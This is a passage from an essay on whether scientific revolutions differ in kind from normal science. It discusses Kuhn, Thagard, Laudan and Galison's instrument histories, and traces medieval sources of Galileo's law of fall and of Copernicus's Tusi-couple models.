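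Kuhn expected breakdowns in communication to accompany a change of lexicon, but in the Devonian case the lexicon changed without one. Wray finds that the events Kuhn called revolutions "are a diverse lot", but thinks three conditions drawn from Kuhn's work distinguish them from other changes. A revolution changes a taxonomy, it follows disappointment with existing practices, and the two sides cannot settle it by appealing to shared standards. The Devonian case meets the first condition and fails the third. If three conditions define a revolution, an episode can meet some but not all of them, so intermediate cases are again possible.

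The no-overlap principle has exceptions. A flea is both an insect and a parasite, though neither category contains the other. Biologists use both terms without trouble because one describes an animal's ancestry and the other its way of life. Kuhn would have to say that the principle applies only to terms within the same system of classification. But then astronomers could keep "wanderer" and "body that circles the sun" as answers to two different questions. The terms would no longer conflict, and the revolution would be a change in astronomers' beliefs about what moves.

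Mladenović explains that Kuhn recognised a further difficulty in his notes. Some of the most important scientific terms, which he called *singletons*, do not belong to a classification. A child learns "swan" partly by learning that swans are not ducks, but mass and force have no such contrasting terms. Students learn these terms together with a law, such as *F* = *ma*, and the terms change their meaning when the law changes. Kuhn thought that singletons were the main source of incommensurability in mature sciences, yet his notes suggest that he doubted whether the no-overlap principle applied to all of them. He had not resolved this when he died. The test is therefore less clear for the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, the sort of case it most needed to explain, than it is for birds and planets.

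### New specialties as new species

Kuhn noticed that a field usually has more specialties after a revolution than before it. Some split off from a parent field, as many sciences did from philosophy and medicine. Others form where two fields overlap, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. Kuhn wrote that people at first welcome these as steps towards unity, but the new specialty seldom merges with either parent field. It acquires its own journals, professional society and university departments, and a lexicon that differs in places from those of neighbouring fields.

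Kuhn had once likened a revolution to a mutation, but he now compared it to *speciation*, the process by which one species becomes two. A new species has to stop interbreeding with its relatives, or the differences between them would disappear. Kuhn suggested that differences between lexicons isolate scientific communities in a similar way. They make it harder for outsiders to join in, and so allow each specialty to develop sharper tools for a narrower range of problems. He accepted this with mixed feelings, since it means that scientists may have to give up the unity of knowledge in order to gain more knowledge.

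Kuhn had already compared science to evolution on the last pages of his 1962 book, so his later turn to evolution was less abrupt than the personal paradigm shift that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes. The 1962 comparison was between older theories and later ones. In 1990 he added a comparison between specialties that exist at the same time.

The new comparison weakens the link between revolutions and replacement. Ptolemaic astronomy was abandoned after Copernicus and Kepler, but genetics and biochemistry continued after molecular biology emerged. McDowell (2025) also distinguishes incommensurability between successive lexicons from the creation of new lexicons as disciplines divide. In McDowell's view, historians have to recognise the problems that scientists developed an old vocabulary to solve before they can understand it. A new specialty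 can have new terms simply because it has new problems, without contradicting anyone.

Biologists find it hard to recognise speciation until some time after it has happened, and even then they can't date it. Kuhn thought this was also true of revolutions. A physicist or a funding body would therefore have little chance of identifying a revolution at its start.

Speciation is an awkward model for a difference in kind because it can happen gradually. The greenish warbler lives in a ring of populations around the Tibetan plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but where the two ends meet in Siberia, the birds generally behave as separate species. Kuhn's own argument about swans and geese implies that intermediate populations like these make a boundary arbitrary.

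Kuhn could have defended himself by separating the question of whether two lexicons differ in kind from the question of how large the steps between them were. Swans and geese are plainly different kinds today, although a long series of intermediate birds once connected them through a common ancestor. In the same way, the lexicons of Ptolemy and Newton may differ in kind even if every step between them was small. Kuhn said something like this in 1990, when he wrote that no change in a lexicon is "ever vast", though small ones can have large effects. This defence preserves a difference in kind between the old science and the new one, but it does not show that the individual steps differed in kind from those of normal science.

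### Thagard's nine grades

In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), Paul Thagard offered a finer scale of nine ways a system of concepts can change, from the slightest to the most drastic. He illustrated many of them with whales, but most also have examples in astronomy.

| Grade | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding an instance | Uranus is a planet |
| 2 | Adding a minor rule | Mars often looks red |
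| 3 | Adding a rule that does much explanatory work | Planets move in ellipses |
| 4 | Adding a part | Saturn has rings |
| 5 | Adding a relation between kinds | An asteroid is a kind of planet |
| 6 | Adding a concept | Satellite |
| 7 | Dropping a distinction | Heavenly and earthly matter are the same |
| 8 | Moving a concept to another branch | The earth is a planet |
| 9 | Changing the basis of the classification | Species are grouped by descent, not likeness |

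Thagard associated revolutions with the last two grades, which he called *branch jumping* and *tree switching*. He agreed with Kuhn that such changes are hard to make piece by piece. Darwin's theory was his main example of tree switching, because it gave naturalists a new reason for putting two species in the same group.

Thagard's scale undermines the idea that there are exactly two kinds of change, but it doesn't show that revolutionary change is a matter of degree. Its nine grades are different kinds of change, and nobody can reach the eighth simply by doing more of the second. The no-overlap principle also suggests where to draw a line. Scientists can make the first six changes by adding to their lexicon, whereas the eighth and ninth rearrange it. Only the seventh is doubtful, because a kind formed by merging two others includes them both and so doesn't violate the principle.

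The scale is also an unreliable measure of importance. Replacing circular orbits with ellipses belongs near the bottom because it changed a rule about planets but not their classification, yet Kuhn considered it part of a revolution for astronomers. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union moved Pluto from the planets to a new category of dwarf planets. That was a branch jump, but astronomers still calculated Pluto's orbit as before. A historian using the scale to look for revolutions would also have to judge how much other work depended on the concept that moved.

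### Changing a concept one feature at a time

Thagard and Kuhn both held that the most drastic changes are hard to make one piece at a time. Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen questioned this in *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2006). They borrowed the idea of a *frame* from psychology. A frame represents a concept as a set of attributes, each with several possible values, along with rules about which values occur together.

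Their simplest example develops Kuhn's story about learning to recognise birds. In the seventeenth century John Ray divided birds into water birds and land birds. The frame for his scheme has two attributes, the beak and the foot. A beak can be round or pointed, and a foot webbed or clawed, which gives four possible combinations. Ray's scheme used only two. Water birds had round beaks and webbed feet, and land birds had pointed beaks and clawed feet.

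Naturalists then learned of the screamer, a South American bird with a pointed beak and webbed feet. In Kuhn's terms it seemed to belong to two kinds at once, so they had to redesign the lexicon. The frame shows that they could do this in stages, first dropping the rule that connected beaks with feet, then adding attributes such as plumage, and later drawing new groups. At every stage they and defenders of the old scheme recognized enough of the same attributes to argue about particular birds. In *Continuity through Revolutions* (2000), Chen and Barker had already concluded that scientists can replace a whole taxonomy gradually and without a crisis.

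This is a serious objection to the claim that revolutionary change is holistic. It shows how a community could move from one lexicon to an incompatible one through steps that each make sense in terms of the one before. But the evidence is partly a reconstruction. Ray did not write down a frame, and a historian who chose different attributes might find a sharper break or a smoother transition.

Andersen, Barker and Chen applied the same method to astronomy. Copernicus still explained the planets' motions by rotating spheres that carried them, as astronomers had done for centuries. He moved the earth and the sun but kept most of the rest of the scheme. Kepler dropped the spheres and described each planet as tracing an *orbit*, a path through empty space that depends on a force from the sun. Because an orbit does not carry a planet, astronomers could not get the new concept by adjusting the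 size or speed of a sphere. Andersen, Barker and Chen therefore placed the more serious conceptual break in Kepler's work of 1609, more than sixty years after Copernicus published his system, whereas historians who follow the word "planet" would date the break to Copernicus.

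## Theory, experiment and instruments changing at different times

Historians who date the revolution in astronomy to Copernicus and those who date it to Kepler are tracing different concepts, which changed at different times. According to the wholesale claim, a revolution changes a science's theory, methods, aims, experiments and instruments all at once. The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked this claim by studying methods and aims, and the historian of physics Peter Galison did so by studying laboratories.

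### Laudan on changing one thing at a time

Kuhn wrote in 1962 that a scientist learning a paradigm acquires theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture". If a revolution replaces the whole mixture, the two sides seem to share no methods or aims that could justify the change.

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued that scientists rarely have to choose between whole paradigms, because they revise theories, methods and aims one at a time. He called this the *reticulated model* because the three form a network in which none is more fundamental than the others. Scientists use methods to choose between theories, but they may also learn from a theory that a method is unreliable. They choose methods to serve their aims, and they may drop an aim if they find that no method can achieve it.

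Researchers once tested drugs by comparing patients who took a drug with patients who took nothing. They then learned that people often improve because they believe they have taken a medicine, so they gave the second group a dummy pill. When they learned that doctors' expectations could also affect the results, they stopped telling the doctors which patients had the real drug. New knowledge changed the method twice, while the aim, to find out whether the drug works, stayed the same.

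Larger changes can happen in the same way. If *T*, *M* and *A* stand for a field's theories, methods and aims, the field might pass through these stages:

(*T*₁, *M*₁, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₁, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₂, *A*₁) → (*T*₂, *M*₂, *A*₂).

At each step, scientists keep two of the three and can use them to judge the change in the third. A historian who compares only the first stage with the last finds that they have nothing in common, and may conclude that scientists changed all three at once. Laudan thought this was why Kuhn saw revolutions as wholesale changes.

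One of his historical examples begins in the eighteenth century, when many followers of Newton thought that scientists should draw theories from observation and avoid hypotheses about things nobody can observe. David Hartley nevertheless explained sensation by vibrations in an invisible ether, and Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of invisible particles. Critics objected to their method as well as their theories. Defenders answered that scientists can accept a hypothesis about invisible things if it correctly predicts visible ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century, after the success of the wave theory of light, this method was respectable, and many scientists had stopped expecting their theories to be certain. The new theories came first, and the changes in method and aim took several generations.

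This is good evidence that methods need not change at the same time as theories, but it does not show that scientists can always settle their disagreements by appealing to what they still share. Henry Folse (1990), in *Laudan's Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate*, finds the model attractive because it draws on the history of science without leading to relativism. But the Bohr-Einstein debate is a difficult case for it. Einstein wanted physics to describe what exists whether or not anyone measures it. Bohr thought quantum mechanics had shown this aim to be unattainable for atoms, whereas Einstein concluded from the conflict between the theory and his aim that the theory was incomplete. Laudan's model allows both arguments and does not determine which should win.

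In *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, Martinez objects that past examples cannot guarantee that future revolutions will be piecemeal. That is true, but the claim that revolutions are wholesale is about revolutions in general, so a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it.

### Galison's three diagrams

Laudan's network has no separate place for instruments, but Galison (1988) gave them one in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*. He argued that philosophers' views about theory and experiment had influenced where historians placed the breaks in the history of science, and he drew three diagrams to show how.

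The first diagram represents the view of the logical positivists, philosophers based mainly in Vienna in the 1920s who hoped to build all scientific knowledge on simple reports of observation. A long unbroken bar at the bottom stands for observations, which accumulate. The row of separate blocks above it stands for theories, which are replaced over time.

The next diagram represents the *antipositivists*, Galison's name for Kuhn, Feyerabend and others who argued that observation depends on theory. Theory is now at the bottom and observation on top, and both layers break at the same points. Change in this picture is wholesale, because scientists who replace a theory also replace the observations that depended on it.

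Galison thought both groups had assumed a fixed order of importance between theory and experiment. They could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same history. Carl Hempel, a philosopher in the positivist tradition, used the hydrogen spectrum to show how science advances from facts to theories. Anders Ångström measured the lines, Johann Balmer found a formula for them, and Bohr explained the formula. Lakatos replied that Balmer's absence would hardly have delayed physics, because theorists would have derived his formula anyway. Bohr's route fits neither account, because he came across Balmer's formula only after developing most of his atomic model, and then used it to extend the theory.

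Galison's own diagram has separate layers for theory, experiment and instruments. Each layer has breaks, but they usually fall at different times from those in the other layers, like the staggered joints in a brick wall. He called the layers *intercalated*, meaning inserted between one another. No layer is permanently at the bottom. The breaks may fall differently in each field, so the diagram represents a class of possible histories.

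Galison thought that science is stronger when breaks in theory, experiment and instruments come at different times. He compared science to a brick wall, which could split along the joints if the mason stacked bricks directly on top of one another. The comparison proves nothing about physics, and he admitted that it does not show how the layers interact or how scientists add new pieces. He gave a better reason in a later essay, *Trading Zone*, where he argued that when a radically new theory appears, experimenters can be expected to test it with their best-established instruments, not untried ones. If they changed the theory, the experiment and the instrument together and got a surprising result, they would have little idea which was at fault.

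### Cloud chambers and ceramics

The cloud chamber shows how an instrument can have a history of its own. In the 1890s the Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson began making artificial clouds by suddenly expanding moist air, which cools it. He found that droplets form around *ions*, electrically charged atoms or molecules. A fast charged particle leaves a trail of ions, so in the chamber a visible line of droplets forms along its path. Wilson began photographing these lines in 1911.

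Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, points out that Wilson was doing meteorology and physics at once, although the Royal Society's archive divides his notebooks into a separate series for each. He was looking for the simplest possible raindrop, one that forms around a single ion, and that drop also marked the ion's position. His techniques came from Victorian photography and weather research rather than from a theory of the atom. Nobody who read his early plans for studying clouds could have known that he was developing one of the main instruments of atomic physics.

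Physicists were using the cloud chamber before Bohr published his atom in 1913, and they kept using it after quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's theory. In 1932 Carl Anderson used one to discover the positron, a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Antipositivists liked to cite this discovery, because a track that looked like an electron going up could become a positron going down once physicists had the new concept. However, Anderson had a way to tell the two apart. In a magnetic field of strength *B*, a particle with charge *q* and momentum *p* moves in a curve of radius

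*r* = *p*/(*qB*).

Anderson put a lead plate across the chamber. A particle loses momentum in the lead, so its track curves more tightly on the side where it comes out. This showed him which way the particle had gone, and he could then tell the sign of its charge from the direction of the curve, without assuming that positrons exist.

The quantum revolution also left much other laboratory work undisturbed. Galison notes that physicists went on measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation from hot bodies through the theoretical upheaval of 1926 and 1927. This shows that their practices continued, but not that their knowledge survived. Mayo (1994) distinguishes several meanings of the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark that experiment has a life of its own. One is that experimental knowledge outlasts changes of theory. Anderson's test supports this stronger reading, since a physicist could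 use it to identify a particle's charge under the old theory or the new one.

Galison used high-temperature superconductors as an example of experiment advancing with little help from theory. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and before 1986 every known example had to be kept within about 23 degrees of absolute zero. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that began to lose its resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. According to Galison, theory had made such materials seem so unlikely that some researchers worked on them without telling their bosses. Even after the discovery, experimenters worried mainly about making samples that behaved consistently, and theorists had almost nothing to tell them.

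Galison somewhat understated the role of theory. Bednorz and Müller searched among metal oxides partly because of a theoretical idea about how electrons distort the surrounding crystal. But the existing theory of superconductivity did not predict their result, and experimenters could make and measure the new materials without first replacing that theory. Galison also described the reverse case, in which string theorists in the 1980s worked closely with mathematicians but had no clear prospect of connecting their theory to experiments.

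### Two families of detectors

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) traced the instruments of particle physics through most of the twentieth century. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) summarises the result as two traditions. The *image tradition* ran from the cloud chamber to photographic emulsions and then to the bubble chamber, in which particles leave trails of bubbles in a liquid. Its members wanted pictures, ideally a "golden event" so clear that a single photograph could establish a new particle. The *logic tradition* ran from the Geiger counter to spark chambers and wire chambers, which register particles electrically. Its members counted many events and argued from statistics.

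Teachers and students carried each tradition forward. Robert Millikan passed the cloud chamber technique on to Anderson, who taught Donald Glaser, the inventor of the bubble chamber. Physicists in the image tradition therefore inherited ways of analysing tracks while theories of matter were changing. The two traditions merged in the last quarter of the century, when electronic detectors could produce detailed pictures of large numbers of events.

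Instruments also have their own breaks in continuity. A physicist could operate a small cloud chamber almost alone, whereas a large bubble chamber in the 1960s needed about a hundred people, including engineers and staff who scanned the photographs. This was a major change in how physicists worked, and no change of theory had required it.

### Inverting the quantifiers

Galison described his view in *Trading Zone* as the result of inverting the quantifiers in the positivists' claim. Quantifiers are the logical expressions "for every" and "there is", whose order can change what a sentence means. "There is a key that opens every door" means that a single key opens them all, while "for every door there is a key that opens it" allows each door to have a different key.

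The positivists believed in a master key, an observation language that survives every change of theory:

There is a practice *p* such that, for every break *b*, *p* continues through *b*.

The antipositivists denied this, and Galison agreed with them. But he thought they had gone too far in concluding that nothing continues through a major break. The denial leaves room for a weaker claim:

For every break *b*, there is a practice *p* such that *p* continues through *b*.

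Galison put this forward as a possibility for historians to investigate, not as a law. An imaginary field shows how both the antipositivists' denial and the weaker claim can be true. Suppose that its theories, experiments and instruments each change twice, on these invented dates:

| Layer | Old form | Middle form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | until 1920 | 1920–1955 | from 1955 |
| Experiment | until 1935 | 1935–1965 | from 1965 |
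| Instruments | until 1910 | 1910–1945 | from 1945 |

No single layer of theory, experiment or instruments provides continuity through all six breaks, but two of the three continue through each one. When the theory changes in 1920, physicists can test the new one with familiar experiments and with instruments they have used for ten years. If all three layers had changed together in 1920 and again in 1955, the field would still have had six changes, but nothing would have continued through either date.

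A historian who compared the field in 1930 and 1960 would find that its theory, experiments and instruments were all different. This could look like evidence of a wholesale revolution, although no two of the three ever changed in the same year. Galison similarly concludes that if meaning A overlaps with B, B with C, and C with D, A and D may still have nothing in common.

### Whether the layers hold together

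Galison saw a serious problem with his own account. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders go to different meetings, read different journals, and often disagree about what exists and how to prove it. Kuhn had used such differences to identify separate communities with incommensurable beliefs. If theory, experiment and instruments are that far apart, continuity in one can hardly support another, and Galison worried that these layers would separate "like decaying plywood".

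His solution was the *trading zone*, a setting in which groups agree on how to exchange things without agreeing on what the things mean. He borrowed the idea from anthropology. In the southern Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner with more money. The landowners did not believe this, but the two groups could still agree on the price of eggs.

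His main example from physics was the mass of fast electrons. Kuhn had argued that physicists could measure Newton's mass and Einstein's in the same way only at low speeds. But Bucherer, and Walter Kaufmann before him, measured how electric and magnetic fields deflected very fast electrons, in order to compare theories that disagreed about what mass is. Max Abraham thought an electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field. Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether, and Einstein made no assumption about its structure. Lorentz and Einstein still predicted the same increase in an electron's resistance to sideways deflection, but Abraham predicted a smaller one. At moderate speeds, his formula was approximately

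*m* = *m*₀(1 + 2*v*²/5*c*²),

where *m*₀ is the mass at low speed. At half the speed of light, his exact formula gives an increase of about 12 per cent, against 15 per cent for Lorentz and Einstein.

All these theorists understood that the measurements mattered for their theories. When Kaufmann's results seemed to favour Abraham, Lorentz wrote that he would have to give up his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment correctly, but he analysed the data and suggested an experiment of his own. These responses are strong evidence against the view that people with different concepts of mass could not share a test. They do not show that the theorists meant the same thing by "mass", and Galison thought they did not.

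Trading can also change a theory. During the Second World War, Julian Schwinger worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Maxwell's equations described the microwaves inside a metal junction, but the calculations were too complicated for everyday use. Engineers often replaced a complicated device with a simple imaginary circuit that behaved the same way from outside, and Schwinger learned to do this for microwaves. After the war he treated the quantum theory of electrons and light similarly, using a few measurable quantities to account for high-energy processes that nobody could observe in detail. He later acknowledged the connection to the engineering practice, which was older than the quantum theory.

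### Objections to Galison's history

The historian Jeff Hughes, reviewing *Image and Logic* in the 1999 symposium, objected that it exaggerated the split between images and counting. In 1932 Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini placed Geiger counters above and below a cloud chamber, so that the chamber took a picture only when a particle had just passed through. This combined the two traditions about half a century before the merger Galison describes. Hughes also thought Galison had chosen instruments that later proved important. In the 1920s the cloud chamber was only one of several sources of evidence, and physicists weighed them against one another. Blackett's 1924 evidence that nitrogen nuclei could be broken up came from eight tracks out of about 400,000.

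The philosopher Kent Staley went further in an article whose title asked what was wrong with the distinction between image and logic, and which Staley (2000) cites in his review of the book. He argued that both traditions used the same statistical form of argument, even when they relied on a single golden event. One photograph is convincing only if ordinary processes would very rarely produce a similar one. If physicists expect an average of *b* such imitations in a whole experiment, the probability of getting at least one is

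1 − e^(−*b*).

This is about 0.1 per cent when *b* is 0.001 but 39 per cent when *b* is 0.5, so the same photograph could be a discovery in the first case and almost worthless as evidence in the second.

Staley's objection weakens Galison's claim that the two traditions had different standards of proof and needed a trading zone to communicate, but it does less to weaken his case against wholesale change. If physicists with different detectors shared a form of statistical argument, that form of argument, too, could survive a change of theory or instrument.

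Alan Chalmers, the historian of atomism, asked in the same symposium how much of what Galison described was new to modern physics. He thought the formula for water had a similarly mixed history. Chemists established that it was H₂O by combining work on gases, electrolysis, crystals and organic compounds, and the result can't be credited to one person or assigned a single date. This suggests that partly separate practices supported one another long before physicists built giant detectors.

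The idea that theory, experiment and instruments change at different times is harder to apply when the same people build the instruments, do the experiments and invent the theories. Galison replied that the idea is useful only where these practices are partly independent. Historians therefore have to show that independence in each case. Otherwise, they could always divide a revolution into enough layers to find something that continued.

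### Sharp breaks within a layer

Galison's evidence refutes the wholesale claim as a general rule, but Kuhn did not consistently go that far. In the chapter where he wrote that scientists work in a different world after a revolution, he also wrote that their work still includes "many of the same manipulations, performed with the same instruments". He could therefore have accepted much of the history of the cloud chamber.

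The claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind is largely unaffected if theory, experiment and instruments change at different times. Galison called the change of theory in 1926 and 1927 startling, and that change is no smaller just because physicists went on measuring spectra. Scientists may still drop a basic commitment abruptly within any one of the three, and staggering these breaks doesn't reduce their number.

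This uneven timing is a greater problem for Kuhn's claim that normal and revolutionary periods succeed one another. While theorists were replacing the foundations of physics, many experimenters were making routine measurements with familiar equipment. Kuhn could again reply that these were separate communities. But then a date such as 1926 marks a revolution only for the theorists, and historians need a different date for the experimenters, if the experimenters had a revolution at all.

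## Continuity in histories of the Scientific Revolution

The Scientific Revolution took about two hundred years. In 1500 nearly all European scholars believed that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe, and they explained motion in Aristotle's terms. By 1700 most leading astronomers believed that the earth circled the sun, and Newton had explained the fall of a stone and the path of the moon by the same laws. If normal and revolutionary science differ sharply anywhere, the difference should be easy to see in the largest change that historians have called a scientific revolution. But historians have argued since the early twentieth century about whether the Scientific Revolution broke with the Middle Ages at all.

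### Duhem and Koyré

Duhem, who had traced the ancestry of Newton's law of attraction back to Aristotle, thought that Galileo and his contemporaries had mostly developed medieval ideas, a view called the *continuity thesis*. In a 1913 passage quoted in Schemmel's *Medieval Representations of Change and Their Early Modern Application* (2010), he wrote that scholars before Galileo already knew two essential laws of falling bodies, and that Galileo could offer new arguments for them but did not have to invent them. The historian A. C. Crombie later made a similar case for scientific method, tracing it to thirteenth-century Oxford, where Robert Grosseteste described how to test explanations against experience.

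Even Duhem allowed for one break, so he moved the revolution to an earlier date more than he abolished it. He suggested that if modern science had a birthday, it was in 1277, when the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, including the claim that God could not move the heavens in a straight line.

Alexandre Koyré argued for a rupture in *Études Galiléennes* (1939). He thought Galileo had to give up a world in which every body has its natural place and think instead of bodies moving through uniform, geometrical space. Koyré saw this as a change in thought, inspired by Plato, in which new experiments played little part.

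Herbert Butterfield, a political historian, brought a similar view to a wide audience in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949). He held that scientists had often kept the same facts and fitted them into a new framework. He also wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". But the revolution he described was not sudden, since his book covers 1300 to 1800 and includes a chapter on the "postponed" revolution in chemistry.

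### The mean-speed theorem

The best evidence for Duhem comes from the study of motion. In 1335 William Heytesbury, a logician at Merton College, Oxford, stated what historians call the *mean-speed theorem*. A body whose speed increases evenly travels as far as a body that moves for the same time at the middle speed. If the speed rises from *u* to *v* during a time *t*, the distance is

*s* = (*u* + *v*)*t*/2.

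Suppose a cart accelerates steadily from rest to 8 metres per second in 4 seconds. Its middle speed is 4 metres per second, so it covers 16 metres. In the first 2 seconds it reaches 4 metres per second and covers 4 metres. Doubling the time therefore quadruples the distance.

Around 1350 Nicole Oresme, who taught in Paris, proved the theorem with a diagram. He drew time as a horizontal line and speed as vertical lines rising from it. The cart's motion forms a triangle 4 units long and 8 high, with an area of 16. A steady motion at the middle speed forms a rectangle 4 units long and 4 high, which has the same area. Oresme took the area to represent the distance. He also stated that the areas of such triangles grow as the square of their length. When the length represents time, this is the mathematical form of the law of fall Galileo announced in 1604.

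However, Oresme did not apply it to falling bodies. He and the Oxford logicians were developing a general theory of change, and the same diagrams could represent the heat along an iron rod or the strength of a virtue. They did not measure the "degrees" of heat or speed they compared. According to Schemmel, some scholars mentioned a falling stone as an example of *uniform* motion, because all its parts fall at the same speed. For motion that speeds up evenly, they were as likely to cite Socrates walking faster and faster. The strongest single fact in Duhem's favour is that the Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto said in the mid-sixteenth century that a falling body gains speed evenly with time, though he mentioned it only in passing, as an illustration.

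### What Galileo added

Galileo wanted to know how real bodies fall. Schemmel reports that he probably found the law of fall through experiments and reasoning about projectiles, which counts against Koyré's view that experiments hardly mattered. When Galileo tried to explain the law in 1604, he assumed that a falling body's speed grows in proportion to the distance it has fallen, which contradicts the law. He used a triangle like Oresme's, but with the long side standing for distance instead of time.

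René Descartes and the English mathematician Thomas Harriot independently made the same mistake. As late as 1634, Descartes stated the correct law of fall and then illustrated it with a ball that takes three moments to fall one distance and one moment to fall the next equal distance. By that law, the second distance should take about 1.24 moments.

Koyré, who did not know Harriot's notes, considered the agreement between Galileo and Descartes the most striking coincidence in the history of science. Schemmel's simpler explanation is that Galileo, Descartes and Harriot had all inherited the same diagrams. Medieval scholars had drawn time along the base because all change takes time. Someone studying how distance, time and speed are related in a falling body's motion had no such reason to put time there, but at first nobody noticed that the choice mattered.

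Galileo discovered the error by combining the law with another result, the *double distance rule*. A body that moves steadily at the cart's final speed for the same 4 seconds covers 32 metres, twice as far as the cart. In general 2*s* = *vt*. If the distance also grows as the square of the time, so that *s* = *kt*² for some constant *k*, then

*v* = 2*s*/*t* = 2*kt*,

and the speed grows with time. The cart shows the difference. After 16 metres it has gone four times as far as it had after 4 metres, but it is moving only twice as fast.

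In his *Discourses* of 1638, Galileo proved the law from the assumption that speed grows evenly with time, using a version of the mean-speed theorem. He also described timing a ball as it rolled down a groove in a sloping board. His proof was not rigorous, and Christiaan Huygens gave a better one in 1673.

Historians still disagree about how well Galileo disposed of his earlier assumption. If speed is proportional to distance, a body already in motion follows

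*s* = *s*₀*e*^(*ct*),

where *s*₀ is the distance at the start and *c* is a constant. It needs as long to go from one millimetre to two as from one metre to two, so a body at rest would never start to fall. Galileo argued instead that the fall would be instantaneous. Schemmel considers his argument invalid, because it uses the mean-speed theorem where it does not hold. Norton and Roberts, in *Galileo's Refutation of the Speed-Distance Law of Fall Rehabilitated*, reply that Galileo correctly found that the body would fall every distance in the same time, and went wrong only at the last step, by failing to see that this time is infinite.

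Duhem was therefore right about the theorem, but he underestimated how much work remained. Three able mathematicians who had the medieval diagrams did not arrive at the law of fall simply by studying them.

### Two circles that make a straight line

Copernicus's astronomy is a similar case. In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travels around a larger one. To match the observations, Ptolemy had the centre move at a constant rate as seen from the *equant*, a point away from the middle of the larger circle, so the centre had to speed up and slow down along its path. Many Islamic astronomers objected because they believed the heavens consist of solid spheres, each turning uniformly.

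In 1235 the Persian astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, who later directed the observatory at Maragha in north-western Iran, told his patron that he had an elegant solution. It depends on a device now called the *Tusi couple*. He took ten years to publish the solution and another sixteen to bring it to its mature form, and he never managed to apply it to Mercury (Ragep 2014, *From Tūn to Turun*).

A circle of radius *r* sits inside a circle of radius 2*r* and touches it at one point. The large circle turns through an angle *θ* and carries the small one with it, while the small one turns through 2*θ* in the opposite direction. Consider the point on the small circle that started where the two touched. Measured from the middle of the large circle, the small circle's centre is now at (*r* cos *θ*, *r* sin *θ*). Measured from that centre, the point is at (*r* cos *θ*, −*r* sin *θ*). The vertical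 parts cancel, so the point's position is

*x* = 2*r* cos *θ*, *y* = 0.

The point slides back and forth along a diameter even though both circles turn uniformly. If *r* is 1, the point starts 2 units from the middle, is 1 unit away when the large circle has turned 60 degrees, and reaches the middle at 90 degrees. This device let al-Tusi move the centre of an epicycle towards and away from the earth without breaking the rule of uniform rotation.

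Copernicus objected to the equant for the same reason. In *De revolutionibus* (1543) he used a version of the couple with two equal circles to model Mercury, the planets' north-south motions, and slow oscillations he attributed to the earth's axis. His model of the moon is also mathematically equivalent to one by Ibn al-Shatir, a fourteenth-century astronomer in Damascus, according to *Where Did Copernicus Obtain the Tools to Build His Heliocentric Model?* (2017). Ibn al-Shatir kept the earth at the centre of the universe.

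### Whether Copernicus borrowed it

Nobody has found a Latin translation of the Maragha astronomers' works, or any document showing that Copernicus read them. The case for borrowing depends on the similarities between their models and his, and on the routes by which their work could have reached him. The best-documented route Ragep describes passes through Byzantium. Around 1295 the scholar Gregory Chioniades travelled to Tabriz to study astronomy, and he later described the Tusi couple and al-Tusi's model of the moon in a Greek work. A copy with diagrams was in the Vatican by 1475. Copernicus studied in Italy between 1496 and 1503 and spent part of 1500 in Rome.

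That copy shows that Copernicus could have seen the Tusi couple, but Chioniades wrote too early to know Ibn al-Shatir's models, whose similarity to Copernicus's is more distinctive. Ragep points to Moses Galeano as a possible source for those models. Galeano was a Jewish scholar who knew Ibn al-Shatir's work and visited the Veneto around 1500, but there is no proof that he met Copernicus or any of Copernicus's teachers.

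Ragep also argues from the way ideas develop. Al-Tusi improved his device over 25 years and others built on it, but in Latin Europe the device appears with no sign of the work that led to it. This is suggestive, though authors often leave no record of their early attempts.

The mathematician Viktor Blåsjö, in *A rebuttal of recent arguments for Maragha influence on Copernicus* (2018), thinks that Copernicus could have invented such a simple device himself. In a remark he deleted from his manuscript, Copernicus wrote that "some people" call this motion "along the width of a circle". Ragep takes this as a reference to earlier users of the couple. Blåsjö replies that Copernicus meant only the back-and-forth motion *x* = 2*r* cos *θ*, which anyone can get by following the shadow of a point on a turning wheel. Blåsjö's reading seems more natural, because Copernicus went on to describe how the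 motion speeds up and slows down, not how to produce it. Blåsjö also argues that the letters in Copernicus's diagram resemble those in al-Tusi's because Copernicus labelled the points in the order they appear in his proof, as geometers usually did.

The historian Noel Swerdlow's argument for borrowing has also failed. He thought that Copernicus had misdescribed his own model of Mercury in an early sketch, and must therefore have copied it without understanding it. Blåsjö argued that the description was correct. Nikfahm-Khubravan and Ragep (2019) still maintain that Copernicus had Ibn al-Shatir's models and modified them, but they agree that Swerdlow misread the passage. In *Reply to Nikfahm-Khubravan & Ragep on Copernicus*, Blåsjö points out this agreement but grants that it does not settle whether Copernicus borrowed the models.

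Most historians seem to think that Copernicus borrowed from the Maragha astronomers. Blasjo (2023), in *Copernicus and Maragha*, argues against this view but describes it as the common one. *Astronomy in the Islamic World* (2026), a survey, considers independent invention of the Tusi couple more probable. The agreement of several complicated models is better evidence for borrowing than the couple alone, and it makes some contact likely, but nobody knows by what route.

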